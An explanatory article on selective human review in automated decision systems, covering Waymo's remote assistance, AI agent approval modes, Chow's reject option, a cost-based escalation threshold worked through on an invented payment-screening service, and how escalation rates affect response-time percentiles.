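# Selective human review in automated decision systems: speed, reliability and accountability

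## How a mostly automatic system calls on a person

In selective human review, an automated system settles most cases alone and sends a small share to a person, who decides before anything takes effect. Driverless taxi fleets use a version of it, as do AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends a similar approach for systems that judge welfare claims, in which a claim with conflicting income records should go to an official. Selective review is attractive because people are slow and expensive, and most cases do not need them.

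On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty driverless car from the taxi company Waymo stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. The car's software sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, which is illegal in Texas. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. There was no crash. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), preliminary findings released in March 2026 by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause at that point.

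Waymo's remote staff answer requests from the car's software rather than watching the cars continuously, and the software can use or reject their answers, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at a time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for some 43 cars, which works only if few cars need an answer at the same moment. The fleet has since grown, and a recall at the end of November covered 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Remote staff still step in when a car meets a problem, and the company provides more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026). Waymo's older post *Fleet response* (2024) describes a typical case, in which the software requests help to identify which lane is closed by an unusual arrangement of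 cones at a construction site. The software continues to evaluate the scene while it waits, and Waymo says it resolves the vast majority of such situations without help.

In February 2026, the office of US Senator Edward Markey asked seven driverless-vehicle companies how often their cars request human help, and all seven refused to answer, according to the office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. Every company also claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice from a remote agent. The Austin case counts against that claim, because the car had lawfully stopped and the human answer set it moving again. One incident cannot show how often this happens, and nobody outside the company can calculate a rate without the number of requests.

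### Four ways to involve a person

The usual terms for human involvement in automated systems are broad. The EDPS defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "human in the loop" for any approach in which people take part in a system's operation, including by labeling data or giving feedback. Anyone who has to staff or time such a system needs to know more specifically when the person acts and on which cases.

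When a system requires approval before each action, the software proposes each step and takes it only after a person consents, which delays every step. Claude Code, the programming agent of the AI company Anthropic, works this way by default, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People who approve one prompt after another also stop paying close attention, which Mitchell and colleagues discuss as "approval fatigue".

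Under escalation, the software handles most cases by itself and stops to consult a person only when a case meets some condition. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, gives sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as examples of such conditions.

When a supervisor has the power to stop the system, it acts without waiting for approval unless the supervisor interrupts it. This adds no delay while things go well, but it works only if the supervisor notices trouble early enough.

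Review afterwards begins once a decision has taken effect. The reviewer can reverse the decision or compensate someone for it, and can learn how often the system errs, but the first harm has already happened. *Externalization in LLM Agents* also counts as review afterwards cases where a person inspects an agent's finished work before the agent commits it, though for the person affected, this is closer to approval beforehand.

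People move between these forms as they gain experience. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users relied more on supervision instead, interrupting the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for beginners. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts to when it stops.) The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic cautions that these stops may not come at the right moments. The figures describe one company's product, used overwhelmingly for programming, so they show that the forms mix in practice but give little indication of how they would mix in a bank.

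According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), developers of the large agent platforms have settled on a common pattern in which the agent pauses before a consequential action, presents structured information to a person and resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. Amazon's version has two kinds of pause, one in which the user only confirms the action and one in which the operator can first change its details or add context.

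Work can also be divided by type of task. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) propose letting a system decide alone on low-risk work such as data entry, having it propose decisions under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and limiting it to a supporting role in high-risk work such as surgery. Escalation is more fine-grained because it sorts individual cases within a type of task. One payment may go through at once while another of the same type goes to a person, because something about the second raised its estimated risk.

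Selective human review relies on escalation, which means sending a case from the automated system to a person before the decision takes effect. This person, the reviewer, approves, changes or rejects the system's proposed decision. The escalation threshold is the level of estimated risk or doubt above which a case goes to the reviewer, and the escalation rate is the share of all cases that do. A system also needs a fallback, which is what it does if no one answers by a set time. Several driverless-vehicle companies told Senator Markey's office that their cars typically pull over when they cannot reach an agent in time. Waymo's cars fit the definition of escalation somewhat loosely, because the software may resolve the problem before anyone replies.

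### What the person can change

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) describes a wider range of powers than approving, changing or rejecting a decision. Herrmann defines an intervention as a temporary change that a user makes to the behaviour of an automated process. The system takes over again after a certain time or after that one case.

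An intervention is temporary, which distinguishes it from an emergency stop. Some truck drivers switch off the automatic brake assistant near a motorway entrance, where cars cut in and trigger unwanted braking, and then forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would pause the assistant and restore it after a preset time. An intervention also differs from a reconfiguration, which changes the system permanently. Herrmann gives the example of a knob on an office coffee machine that adds water to a single cup without changing the standard setting. If almost everyone turns the knob the same way, someone should change the standard setting.

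Herrmann ranks interventions on six levels by the mental effort they demand and applies the ranking to both continuous processes, such as driving, and decisions on separate cases, such as warehouse orders.

| Level | What the person does | Example in a continuous process | Example in case decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pauses the process, or rejects a decision until circumstances change | Halting automatic parking while children pass | Delaying an order until a storm is over |
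| 2 | Takes over control, or modifies the decision in the current case | Driving by hand through roadworks | Entering the special requirements of an emergency |
| 3 | Alters data, thresholds or rules for the present situation | Lowering the speed on a scenic road | Removing certain goods from priority handling |
| 4 | Alters parameters or rules to see what happens | Raising an alarm threshold to test whether the alarm is needed | Avoiding one route to see whether deliveries speed up |
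| 5 | Alters parameters or rules for a future period or type of case | Reducing garden watering for some days | Holding some types of order until a supplier updates its warranties |
| 6 | Influences several linked processes or cases, with side effects in mind | Postponing several household appliances until the sun is out | Holding an order for a court ruling although other deliveries depend on it |

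The amount of planning required determines the level. Pausing something requires one decision about when to resume, whereas changing how future cases are handled requires a person to foresee delayed effects. Herrmann derived the order of the levels from action regulation theory, a psychological account of how people set goals, plan and respond to feedback, but did not test that order by experiment.

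A reviewer who handles escalated cases works mostly at Levels 1 and 2, holding, rejecting or modifying individual cases. Raising the escalation threshold for the coming week would belong at Level 5, and raising it permanently would be a reconfiguration, probably done by a manager. Herrmann's user typically steps in after noticing that something is off, whereas under escalation the software determines when the reviewer steps in, and the reviewer may know nothing about the case until it arrives.

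### Speed, reliability and accountability

Response time runs from a case's arrival to a decision that takes effect, including any wait for a person. An average alone can mislead because a few cases may take far longer than the rest. The 95th percentile is the response time that 95 of every 100 cases do not exceed, and the 99th percentile is the equivalent for 99 of every 100. Reliability here means the rate of wrong final decisions across all cases, including those no person saw. Accountability is an identifiable party's duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can question it and impose consequences.

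The highest percentiles can be far above the median. According to Anthropic, half of all Claude Code turns end within about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile had passed 45 minutes by January 2026. These are working times, but waiting times can be spread out in the same way. It also matters which part of the wait a company reports. Waymo reports a median one-way network delay of 150 milliseconds to its American centres and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. These figures exclude the time an agent needs to look at the scene and answer, which will be by far the larger part of the wait in most escalation systems.

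Involving a person almost certainly adds delay, but the benefits are less certain. The EDPS quotes a warning by the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and colleagues that in a badly designed hybrid system "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed" while human bias undermines the machine's consistency. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that "the presence of an overseer does not entail reliable oversight". A reviewer may correct a wrong proposal, but may also overrule a right one, or accept a wrong one without enough checking because a machine made it. This last tendency is known as automation bias.

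Human review does not automatically establish accountability either. Liu and Xu argue that human control gives a basis for allocating responsibility, because people who met their reasonable duties of control at the critical stage can show that they did. The EDPS is more cautious and says that a human presence should not serve to deflect accountability for what the system decides. Both positions are reasonable, and the EDPS's concern is especially relevant where the law requires human oversight, since an organisation can then meet a formal duty just by assigning someone to the role. In Austin, an agent wrongly answered "No", but Waymo chose and trained its agents, wrote the question and built the software that acted on the reply. A record of who typed the answer explains little of what Waymo contributed.

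### An invented payment-screening service

Companies seldom publish the figures an outsider would need to weigh the delay from human review against its benefit, so the example below uses a complete set of assumed figures. Suppose a service screens payments for fraud and proposes to release or block each one. A wrong decision either blocks a genuine payment or releases a fraudulent one.

| Quantity | Assumed value |
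|---|---|
| Payments screened | 6,000 an hour |
| Time for an automatic decision | 0.2 seconds |
| Wrong decisions before any review | 2%, or 120 an hour |
| Escalation rate | 4%, or 240 an hour |
| Wrong proposals among those escalated | A quarter, or 60 an hour |
| Reviewers | 20, each taking four minutes a case |
| Cases the reviewers can handle together | 300 an hour |

Each reviewer can handle 15 cases an hour, which gives a combined capacity of 300 cases an hour. Utilisation is the rate at which cases reach reviewers divided by the rate at which reviewers can handle them. With 240 cases arriving an hour, it is 240 divided by 300, or 80%.

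The threshold is useful in this service because one in four escalated proposals is wrong, compared with one in 96 of the 5,760 payments an hour that go straight through. But those 5,760 still contain 60 wrong decisions, as many as the reviewers see. If reviewers corrected every wrong proposal and left the correct ones alone, the total would fall from 120 wrong decisions an hour to 60. If they approved everything, the total would stay at 120, and 240 payments an hour would still be delayed by at least four minutes each. The total could also rise, because 180 of the proposals reviewers see each hour are correct, and a reviewer could change any of them to something wrong.

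Where real reviewers fall in that range depends on two rates that the assumptions above don't specify. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that reviewers correct, and the wrongful-overturn rate is the share of correct proposals that they change to something wrong. Both rates count only proposals that reach a reviewer.

Anyone running the service would need to know whether it stays fast, both for the typical payment and for the ones that wait, whether reviewers remove more errors than they introduce, and how to tell. The service's review log contains no information about the 60 wrong decisions an hour that never reach a reviewer. Finding those requires a random audit, which checks a random sample of all decisions, including the ones no person reviewed, against the best available evidence of what the right decision was.

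## The rule that decides which cases go to a person

The invented payment service escalates 4% of its cases. The rule behind the escalation threshold determines whether 4% is a sensible share and whether it contains the right payments. The classic rule comes from research on machines that read printed digits on cheques, and a lot of later work builds on it or tries to repair it.

### Chow's reject option

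In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, considered a machine that reads characters printed in magnetic ink. Poor printing and electrical noise sometimes make two characters hard to tell apart, so Chow let the machine reject a character instead of naming it. Each outcome carries a penalty, which is lowest for a correct reading, higher for a rejection and highest for a misreading. The machine calculates the expected penalty for every possible answer, including rejection, and chooses the answer with the lowest. Penalties for misreadings can differ, since reading a 4 as an asterisk may do less harm than reading it as a 9. In a 1970 paper, Chow mentions rescanning and manual inspection as ways to handle rejected items. Agrawala reprints both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977).

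If all misreadings are equally bad, we can assign a loss of 0 to a correct reading, 1 to a misreading and t to a rejection. Naming the most likely character then has an expected loss equal to the chance that it is wrong, while rejecting always has a loss of t. The machine should therefore reject whenever that chance exceeds t. If the loss from manual inspection is a tenth of the loss from a misreading, the machine should name a character only when it is at least 90% sure.

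Chow's 1970 paper also shows how many errors rejection prevents. The machine would have read some of the rejected items correctly, so each rejection prevents less than one error on average. An item at the cut-off has probability t of being misread, so preventing one more error takes about two and a half extra rejections when t is 0.4 and ten when t is 0.1. Chow gives formulas for two classes of item whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. If the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, the machine misreads about 15.9% of all items when it rejects nothing, 11.5% when it rejects 10%, and 4.5% when it rejects a third. To reach 1.8%, it has to reject more than half.

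When there are only two possible answers, Chow's rule produces two cut-offs with a band of doubtful cases between them. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through an example in which a rejection counts as a fifth as bad as an error. The system answers "yes" when the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" when it is below 20%, and rejects everything in between. Probabilities of 88% and 96% both lead to "yes", so the estimates mainly have to be accurate near the cut-offs, which is much easier than being accurate everywhere.

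### The cost rule, step by step

Chow's t is a fixed price for every rejection, whatever happens to the item next. Under escalation a person decides next, and that person may miss an error or create one. A rule for escalation needs five quantities:

- p, the chance that the system's proposal is wrong
- c, the reviewer's catch rate
- f, the reviewer's wrongful-overturn rate
- E, the cost of a wrong final decision
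- K, the cost of the review plus the cost of the delay

If the proposal takes effect without review, the expected cost is pE. If it goes to a reviewer, the service pays K in every case. With probability p the proposal is wrong, and the reviewer misses the error in a share 1 − c of those cases, which adds p(1 − c)E. With probability 1 − p the proposal is right, and the reviewer spoils it in a share f of those cases, which adds (1 − p)fE. Escalation is worthwhile when

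pE > K + p(1 − c)E + (1 − p)fE

Subtracting p(1 − c)E from both sides leaves pcE > K + (1 − p)fE. Dividing by E and collecting the terms in p gives p(c + f) > f + K/E, and so

p > (f + K/E) / (c + f)

For the payment service, assume that reviewers catch 70% of wrong proposals and wrongly overturn 5% of correct ones, and that a wrong decision costs £100. A review costs £2 and causes a delay of about four minutes at £0.50 a minute, so K is £4. The threshold is (0.05 + 0.04) / 0.75, or 12%.

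A payment above the threshold, with a 25% chance of a wrong proposal, has an expected cost of £25 if it goes straight through and £15.25 if a person reviews it. A payment below the threshold, with a 5% chance, has an expected cost of £5 without review and £10.25 with it, so review would roughly double the expected cost.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions, as these variations show. Everything not mentioned in a row stays as before.

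| Assumption changed | Escalate when p exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| Reviewers never make mistakes | 4% |
| Review is free and instant | 6.7% |
| An error costs £1,000 | 7.2% |
| An error costs £10 | 60% |
| Reviewers catch 30% of errors and wrongly overturn 20% of correct proposals | 48% |

With perfect reviewers, the formula reduces to Chow's rule, with a threshold of K/E. Even if reviewers cost nothing and answered at once (the row for free review), the service should not show them a payment with a 3% chance of error, because they would introduce more errors than they corrected. No payment is worth escalating if an error costs less than about £5.70. Every further minute of waiting raises the threshold by two-thirds of a percentage point, so the threshold should rise when a backlog builds.

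If the threshold is in the right place, about one in eight proposals should be wrong among the payments just above it. The service's average across all escalated payments, one wrong proposal in four, cannot show whether this is so. A manager who lowers the threshold because that average looks healthy would add cases from the bottom of the range, where review loses money.

### Where the person does better than the machine

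A model's low confidence is a reason to refer a case to a person only if the person is likely to do better. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a model that detects melanoma but is poor at recognising a type without pigment. Under Chow's rule, the model would pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognising that type, patients would be better off with the model's low-confidence answer. Conversely, the model should pass on more cases of a disease that the doctor knows well, including some where the model is fairly confident.

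Learning to defer, a method from Madras and colleagues, trains the model to reduce the errors of the whole system, including the person's. They prove that this is equivalent to the older approach, which sets a fixed penalty for each case the model rejects, when the person's expected loss is the same on every case. They then simulated three kinds of decision maker: one accurate but taking no account of fairness, one strongly biased and one inconsistent across groups. Deferring models made the combined system more accurate, fairer or both. Deferral affects fairness because a system that sends one group's cases to a biased reviewer passes the bias on to that group. The simulated decision makers had regular faults, though, and real reviewers are probably harder to predict.

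In its simplest form, the rule in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) is to defer a case when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. This assumes that all errors are equally serious and that consulting the expert has no drawbacks. Mozannar and Sontag show that training the model alone and then comparing its reliability with a separate estimate of the expert's can fail. Suppose the cases form two groups, the expert is always right about the larger one, and the model is too simple to handle both. A model trained alone on all the cases does badly on both groups. If it is trained together with the deferral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and learn the smaller one properly. Their method combines the training by treating "defer" as one more answer the model can give.

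That example sends more than half of all cases to a person, which is too many for any fast service. The method allows for a penalty each time it consults a person, and a payment service would need to set that penalty realistically. It would also need records of how reviewers decide on all kinds of cases, because a service that has only shown reviewers its doubtful payments can't know how well they would judge the rest.

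In the cost rule, learning to defer means letting c and f vary with the type of case. If reviewers catch 90% of wrong proposals about transfers between companies and overturn 2% of correct ones, the threshold for those transfers would be 6.5%. For a type of payment where the weaker rates in the table apply, it would be 48%. At an estimated risk of 20%, a transfer between companies would then go to a person, while the other payment would go through without review.

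Later researchers have extended deferral to several experts with different strengths. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces that work and identifies a weakness in the earlier training methods, which may fail to find a combination of model and deferral rule that makes no errors even when one is available. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) considers what happens when the available experts change, as they do between shifts.

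### Stakes and reversibility

Agent products often sort actions by their consequences more than by the agent's confidence. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes three tiers for an agent that works in a web browser. The agent needs the user's confirmation before an action with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it works only while the user actively supervises, and it declines some high-risk tasks. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers set a policy for each tool, under which a person approves, edits or rejects the agent's proposed use of it. The governance framework of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority lists four triggers for human approval: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits the user has set.

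The large advantage of rules based on stakes is that they still work when the system is confidently wrong. Anyone can see how big a payment is or whether a deletion is permanent, whereas the estimate of p comes from the system whose reliability is in question.

The disadvantage is that a person reviews many correct proposals. High stakes alone do not justify that. If every error on a large payment costs £10,000, the threshold under the cost rule is still 6.7%, because a reviewer's mistakes become as expensive as the machine's. The argument for reviewing irreversible actions depends on one kind of mistake being much worse than the other. For example, wrongly deleting a company's records may be a disaster, while wrongly refusing to delete them causes an hour's annoyance.

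To include that difference, let E₁ be the cost of the error the reviewer might catch and E₂ the cost of the error the reviewer might introduce. The same derivation gives

p > (fE₂ + K) / (cE₁ + fE₂)

If a wrong deletion costs £10,000, a wrong refusal costs £50 and the other assumptions stay the same, the threshold is below 0.1%. It then makes sense to escalate every deletion unless the agent is extremely reliable. If an action is easy to undo, E₁ is small and the threshold is high.

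Unequal costs also make the band of doubtful payments lopsided. When either mistake costs £100, as in the original example, the service would release payments automatically below a 12% probability of fraud, block them automatically above 88% and escalate the rest. If releasing a fraudulent payment instead costs £500 and blocking a genuine one costs £20, the service should block anything above a 3.8% probability of fraud when it has no reviewers, but escalate payments between about 1.4% and 26% when it does. Most of that band lies above 3.8%, so the reviewer's main job is to release genuine payments that the service would otherwise have blocked.

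### A second automated check before the person

Chow's rejected characters could go through the scanner again before anyone looked at them. A modern system can similarly have a different model examine each doubtful case, and Anthropic's Claude Code also has an automated check. Such a check typically takes seconds, while a human reviewer takes minutes.

Suppose the payment service adds a second check to its 240 escalated payments an hour, of which 60 have wrong proposals. The check flags 90% of the wrong proposals and 40% of the correct ones, so reviewers receive 54 wrong proposals and 72 correct ones. Their workload falls by almost half, to 126 payments an hour. The other 114 payments go through without review. Six of them have wrong proposals, an error rate of 5.3%, which is well below the 12% threshold, so letting them through is right. Total errors fall slightly, because reviewers would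 have caught about four of those six wrong proposals but made about five of the 108 correct ones wrong.

The result depends on whether the second check makes different mistakes from the first. If both models learned from the same data, they may well be wrong about the same payments. If the second check flagged only 60% of the wrong proposals, it would clear 132 payments, and 24 of them (18%) would have wrong proposals. That is well above the threshold, so the service would have removed human review from cases where it was worth its cost, even though the shorter queue would look like an improvement.

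### Tests of threshold rules

In *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, Muric and Minton (2026) simulated the two-threshold rule to measure how quality changes with the amount of human review. Each simulated batch had 10,000 cases, each with a probability score. They ran each combination of 30 lower and 30 upper thresholds 100 times. Their main measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision, the share of "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true "yes" cases that the system finds.

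When half of the scores clustered near 0 and half near 1, the best pair of thresholds reached an F1 of about 0.93 with people reviewing 20% of cases. Reviewing more than a moderate share of cases added little. Precision rose quickly with a small amount of review and then levelled off, while recall kept improving for longer. The best range of scores to review also depended on the goal, since plain accuracy is highest when people review the cases closest to 50%, but the best range for F1 is usually not centred on 50%.

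Batches with mostly low scores needed much more review than batches with mostly high scores. A likely reason is that F1 gives no credit for correct "no" answers, so each error lowers F1 more when true "yes" cases are rare. Muric and Minton attribute the difference to less confident predictions, but this is less likely because the two sets of scores are mirror images, so confidence should be similar in both. True "yes" cases are also rare in fraud screening, so a team there that judges itself by F1 should expect to need more review.

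More review never did harm in the simulations because the simulated reviewers never made mistakes. With the payment service's reviewers, the curve would flatten and then turn downwards once the service began escalating payments with less than a 6.7% chance of error. The simulations also fix the amount of review and search for the best use of it, which is natural for a service with 20 reviewers on shift. But that amount can be too large or too small. If the last payments that fit within it have a 5% chance of error, the service should not send them to reviewers, and if that chance is 30%, it should probably hire more people.

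*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested a confidence threshold with human raters. The task was to judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models was factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of valid answers that matched the most common one. Separately, 475 people recruited online rated the sentences without help, giving about 5.5 usable ratings per sentence. The combined system used the AI's answer when confidence was above 0.62 and the human raters' majority vote otherwise, which sent 280 sentences (15%) to people.

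| Who judged | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences | Accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| People alone, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI, with people on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people shown search results and evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

A threshold helped because people, though less accurate than the AI overall, were more accurate where it was unsure. The gain of 1.6 percentage points is about 30 more correct sentences. At the study's average pace of 25 ratings an hour, rating the 280 sentences took around 60 hours, or two hours for each extra correct answer. Jain and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.62 because combined accuracy on these same sentences was about highest there, so the gain on new sentences might be somewhat smaller. Combined accuracy was higher than the AI's own at a range of thresholds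 below 0.74.

Further experiments compared nine kinds of assistance with none, using about 72 participants for each. Only search results combined with quoted evidence significantly improved individual accuracy on the 280 sentences. When the AI's own verdict was right, that evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when the verdict was wrong, it did not significantly reduce accuracy. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict helped more when the AI was right, but made raters significantly less accurate when it was wrong. The 91.3% in the table comes from a follow-up with 264 participants who saw only the evidence.

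These results allow a rough check of the cost rule. Individual raters without help were right on 61.5% of the sentences the AI got wrong, and wrong on 28.7% of those it got right. If we use those figures for c and f and assume review is free, the threshold is 0.287 / (0.615 + 0.287), or about 32%, so a sentence goes to a person when the AI's confidence is below 68%. This is fairly close to the cut-off that worked best in the study, although the study used majority votes.

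### Where the rules fail

Every rule that uses p depends on calibration. A system is calibrated if, among the proposals to which it gives a 12% chance of being wrong, about 12% are wrong. Suppose the payment service estimates 6% for a group of payments whose true figure is 18%. They stay below the threshold, and each costs the service £18 on average, when review would have reduced that to £13.50. Good overall calibration can hide such errors, because overestimates for one group of customers cancel out underestimates for another.

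Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are known exactly, which *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes as impossible in practice. The paper's method uses neither probabilities nor error costs, and instead limits how many cases the system may reject. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the optimal trade-off when the estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. For payments, that could mean one cut-off for proposals to release and another for proposals to block, each adjusted against known outcomes.

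Chow proved in 1970 that an organisation can calculate its error rate from the share of cases it rejects at each threshold, without identifying individual errors. Muric and Minton used a similar method on their own company's record-matching system, which had no verified answers, and estimated an F1 above 0.985 with under 3% of pairs going to people. Both methods depend on accurate confidence scores, because an overconfident system would produce an equally high F1 estimate.

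Even a well-calibrated system makes confident errors. The AI rater at Google DeepMind was fairly well calibrated, but its figures imply about 236 errors, of which about 125 were in the 1,638 sentences that never went to a person. Reviewers therefore had no chance to catch more than half of its mistakes. Lowering the threshold for review would let them catch some of these, but they would find few errors for the number of sentences they checked, since only about one in 13 of those sentences was wrong.

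Running a second automated check on the cases that the first system was about to let through can find confident errors with less human effort. The payment service has 5,760 such cases an hour, 60 of them with wrong proposals. A check that flagged half of the wrong ones and 2% of the rest would produce 144 more cases for review, and 21% of them would be wrong, enough to justify a person's time. Added to the original 240, they would exceed the reviewers' capacity of 300 an hour, so the service would also have to send reviewers fewer of the original cases.

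Changed conditions cause a different kind of failure. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes ambiguity from novelty as reasons to reject. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) describes an ambiguous case as one where the right answer is unclear from the available information, and a novel case as one that resembles little or nothing in the training data. A confidence threshold suits ambiguous cases but can miss novel ones completely, because a model may give a confident answer about a case unlike any in its training data. When fraudsters invent a new scam that looks like ordinary rent payments, the service may score those payments as safe and escalate none of them. Catching such cases requires a separate measure of how much a payment differs from past ones, and that measure will also flag many harmless but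 unusual payments.

People's accuracy also changes. Raters from the same pool improved with practice, from 75.1% accuracy without help in the first round of experiments to 82.7% in the third. By then, evidence from the AI no longer made a significant difference, and showing its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate. A threshold based on their early performance would probably have sent them too few sentences by the third round.

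## What escalation does to response time

The cost rule includes a delay of about four minutes for every payment the service escalates. Payments below the threshold have no such delay, so the service responds in 0.2 seconds for 96% of payments and takes more than four minutes for the other 4%.

### The mean of two groups

Three quantities determine the mean response time:

- A, the time the automated system takes
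- H, the extra time when a person decides, including any wait for that person
- r, the escalation rate

The automated system processes every case first, so a case takes A if it goes straight through and A + H if it goes to a reviewer. The mean is therefore

(1 − r)A + r(A + H) = A + rH

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu, 2026) gives an equivalent formula for AI agents in financial services but does not assign numerical values to the formula's terms.

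If an escalated payment waits about 15 seconds behind others and then spends four minutes with a reviewer, H is 255 seconds for the payment service. The mean response time is then 0.2 + 0.04 × 255, or 10.4 seconds. That is about 50 times the automatic time, but no payment takes close to 10 seconds. In each hour of operation, customers spend a combined 17 hours waiting for reviewers and 20 minutes waiting for the software.

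Doubling the software's speed would cut the mean response time by only a tenth of a second. Halving either the escalation rate or the human time would cut it by 5.1 seconds. Halving the escalation rate would remove the whole delay for 120 payments an hour, while halving the human time would shorten the delay for all 240 escalated payments.

### Which percentiles change

The fastest 5,760 of an hour's 6,000 payments take 0.2 seconds, and the slowest 240 take about 255 seconds. The median and the 95th percentile both fall among the fastest 5,760, so they are the same as they would be without reviewers. The 99th percentile falls among the slowest 240.

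In general, an escalation rate below 5% keeps the 95th percentile at automatic speed, and a rate below 1% does the same for the 99th. The table is based on a service that always has enough reviewers to keep the human review time at 255 seconds.

| Escalation rate | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
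| 2% | 5.3 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 255 seconds |
| 4% | 10.4 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 255 seconds |
| 6% | 15.5 seconds | 0.2 seconds | 255 seconds | 255 seconds |

Review times vary in practice, so the 99th percentile response time can be much longer than a typical review. With 4% of payments escalated, the slowest 1% of all payments are the slowest quarter of the escalated ones. If a quarter of reviews take more than seven minutes, the service's 99th percentile is about seven minutes, even if most reviews take four.

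The rule makes the 95th percentile a poor target on its own. Raising the escalation rate from 4.9% to 5.1% adds only half a second to the mean, but it moves the 95th percentile from 0.2 seconds to the time a human review takes. A team with a target for that percentile therefore has a reason to stay just under 5%, whatever the cost rule recommends. Below 5%, the 95th percentile would stay at 0.2 seconds even if reviewers took four hours instead of four minutes.

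The rule also relies on people always being slower than the automated system, which is true of payments but not of every agent. If an agent works for half an hour, a one-minute answer from a person adds little to the total response time.

### Tasks with many steps

A payment requires a single decision, but an AI agent may take dozens of actions to finish one task, and any of them can trigger a pause for human review. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a pause, only about 37% of 100-step tasks will run without one (0.99^100), so even a low escalation rate per step can interrupt most long tasks. For 95% of 100-step tasks to run without a pause, the agent could stop at only about one step in 2,000.

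Real tasks vary greatly in length. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed logs from two programming agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. It counted the tool calls, such as running a command or editing a file, that the agent made for each user request. The median was 2, the 90th percentile was 30 and the 99th was 113. The next table combines those lengths with three assumed chances of a pause at each call.

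| Tool calls in the request | No pause, at 0.1% per call | No pause, at 1% per call | No pause, at 4% per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.8% | 98% | 92% |
| 30 | 97% | 74% | 29% |
| 113 | 89% | 32% | 1% |

At the 4% escalation rate, short requests seldom pause, but long ones, where an agent could save its user the most time, nearly always do. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about business customers, describes a system with a higher rate, built by an engineer at the driverless-vehicle company Nuro. A small model approved about 90% of actions as routine and sent anything sensitive to a person on Slack. If one action in ten needs a person, only about one in 25 requests with 30 actions finishes without a pause.

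These calculations probably overstate the number of interrupted tasks, because risky steps tend to cluster. A task that deletes files may trigger five pauses while the next four tasks trigger none. For the same average rate of pauses, clustering lets more tasks finish without interruption and makes the interrupted ones slower.

People seem to approve a smaller share of steps when tasks are long. In its study of agent autonomy, Anthropic estimated that 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who grant agents more independence anyway.

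### The parts of a human answer

When a system escalates a decision to a person, the response time includes network time and the time the person takes to notice the request, understand it and decide. In a letter to driverless-vehicle companies, Senator Markey asked how long it takes a person to begin interacting with a request, and how long the vehicle takes to act once that person intervenes. The truck company Aurora gave neither figure in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

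Companies disclose network time more readily than any other part of the response time. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds, with worst cases of 333 milliseconds at Zoox and 500 at May Mobility. Delays of that size could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but in the payment service, half a second would be 0.2% of the human time.

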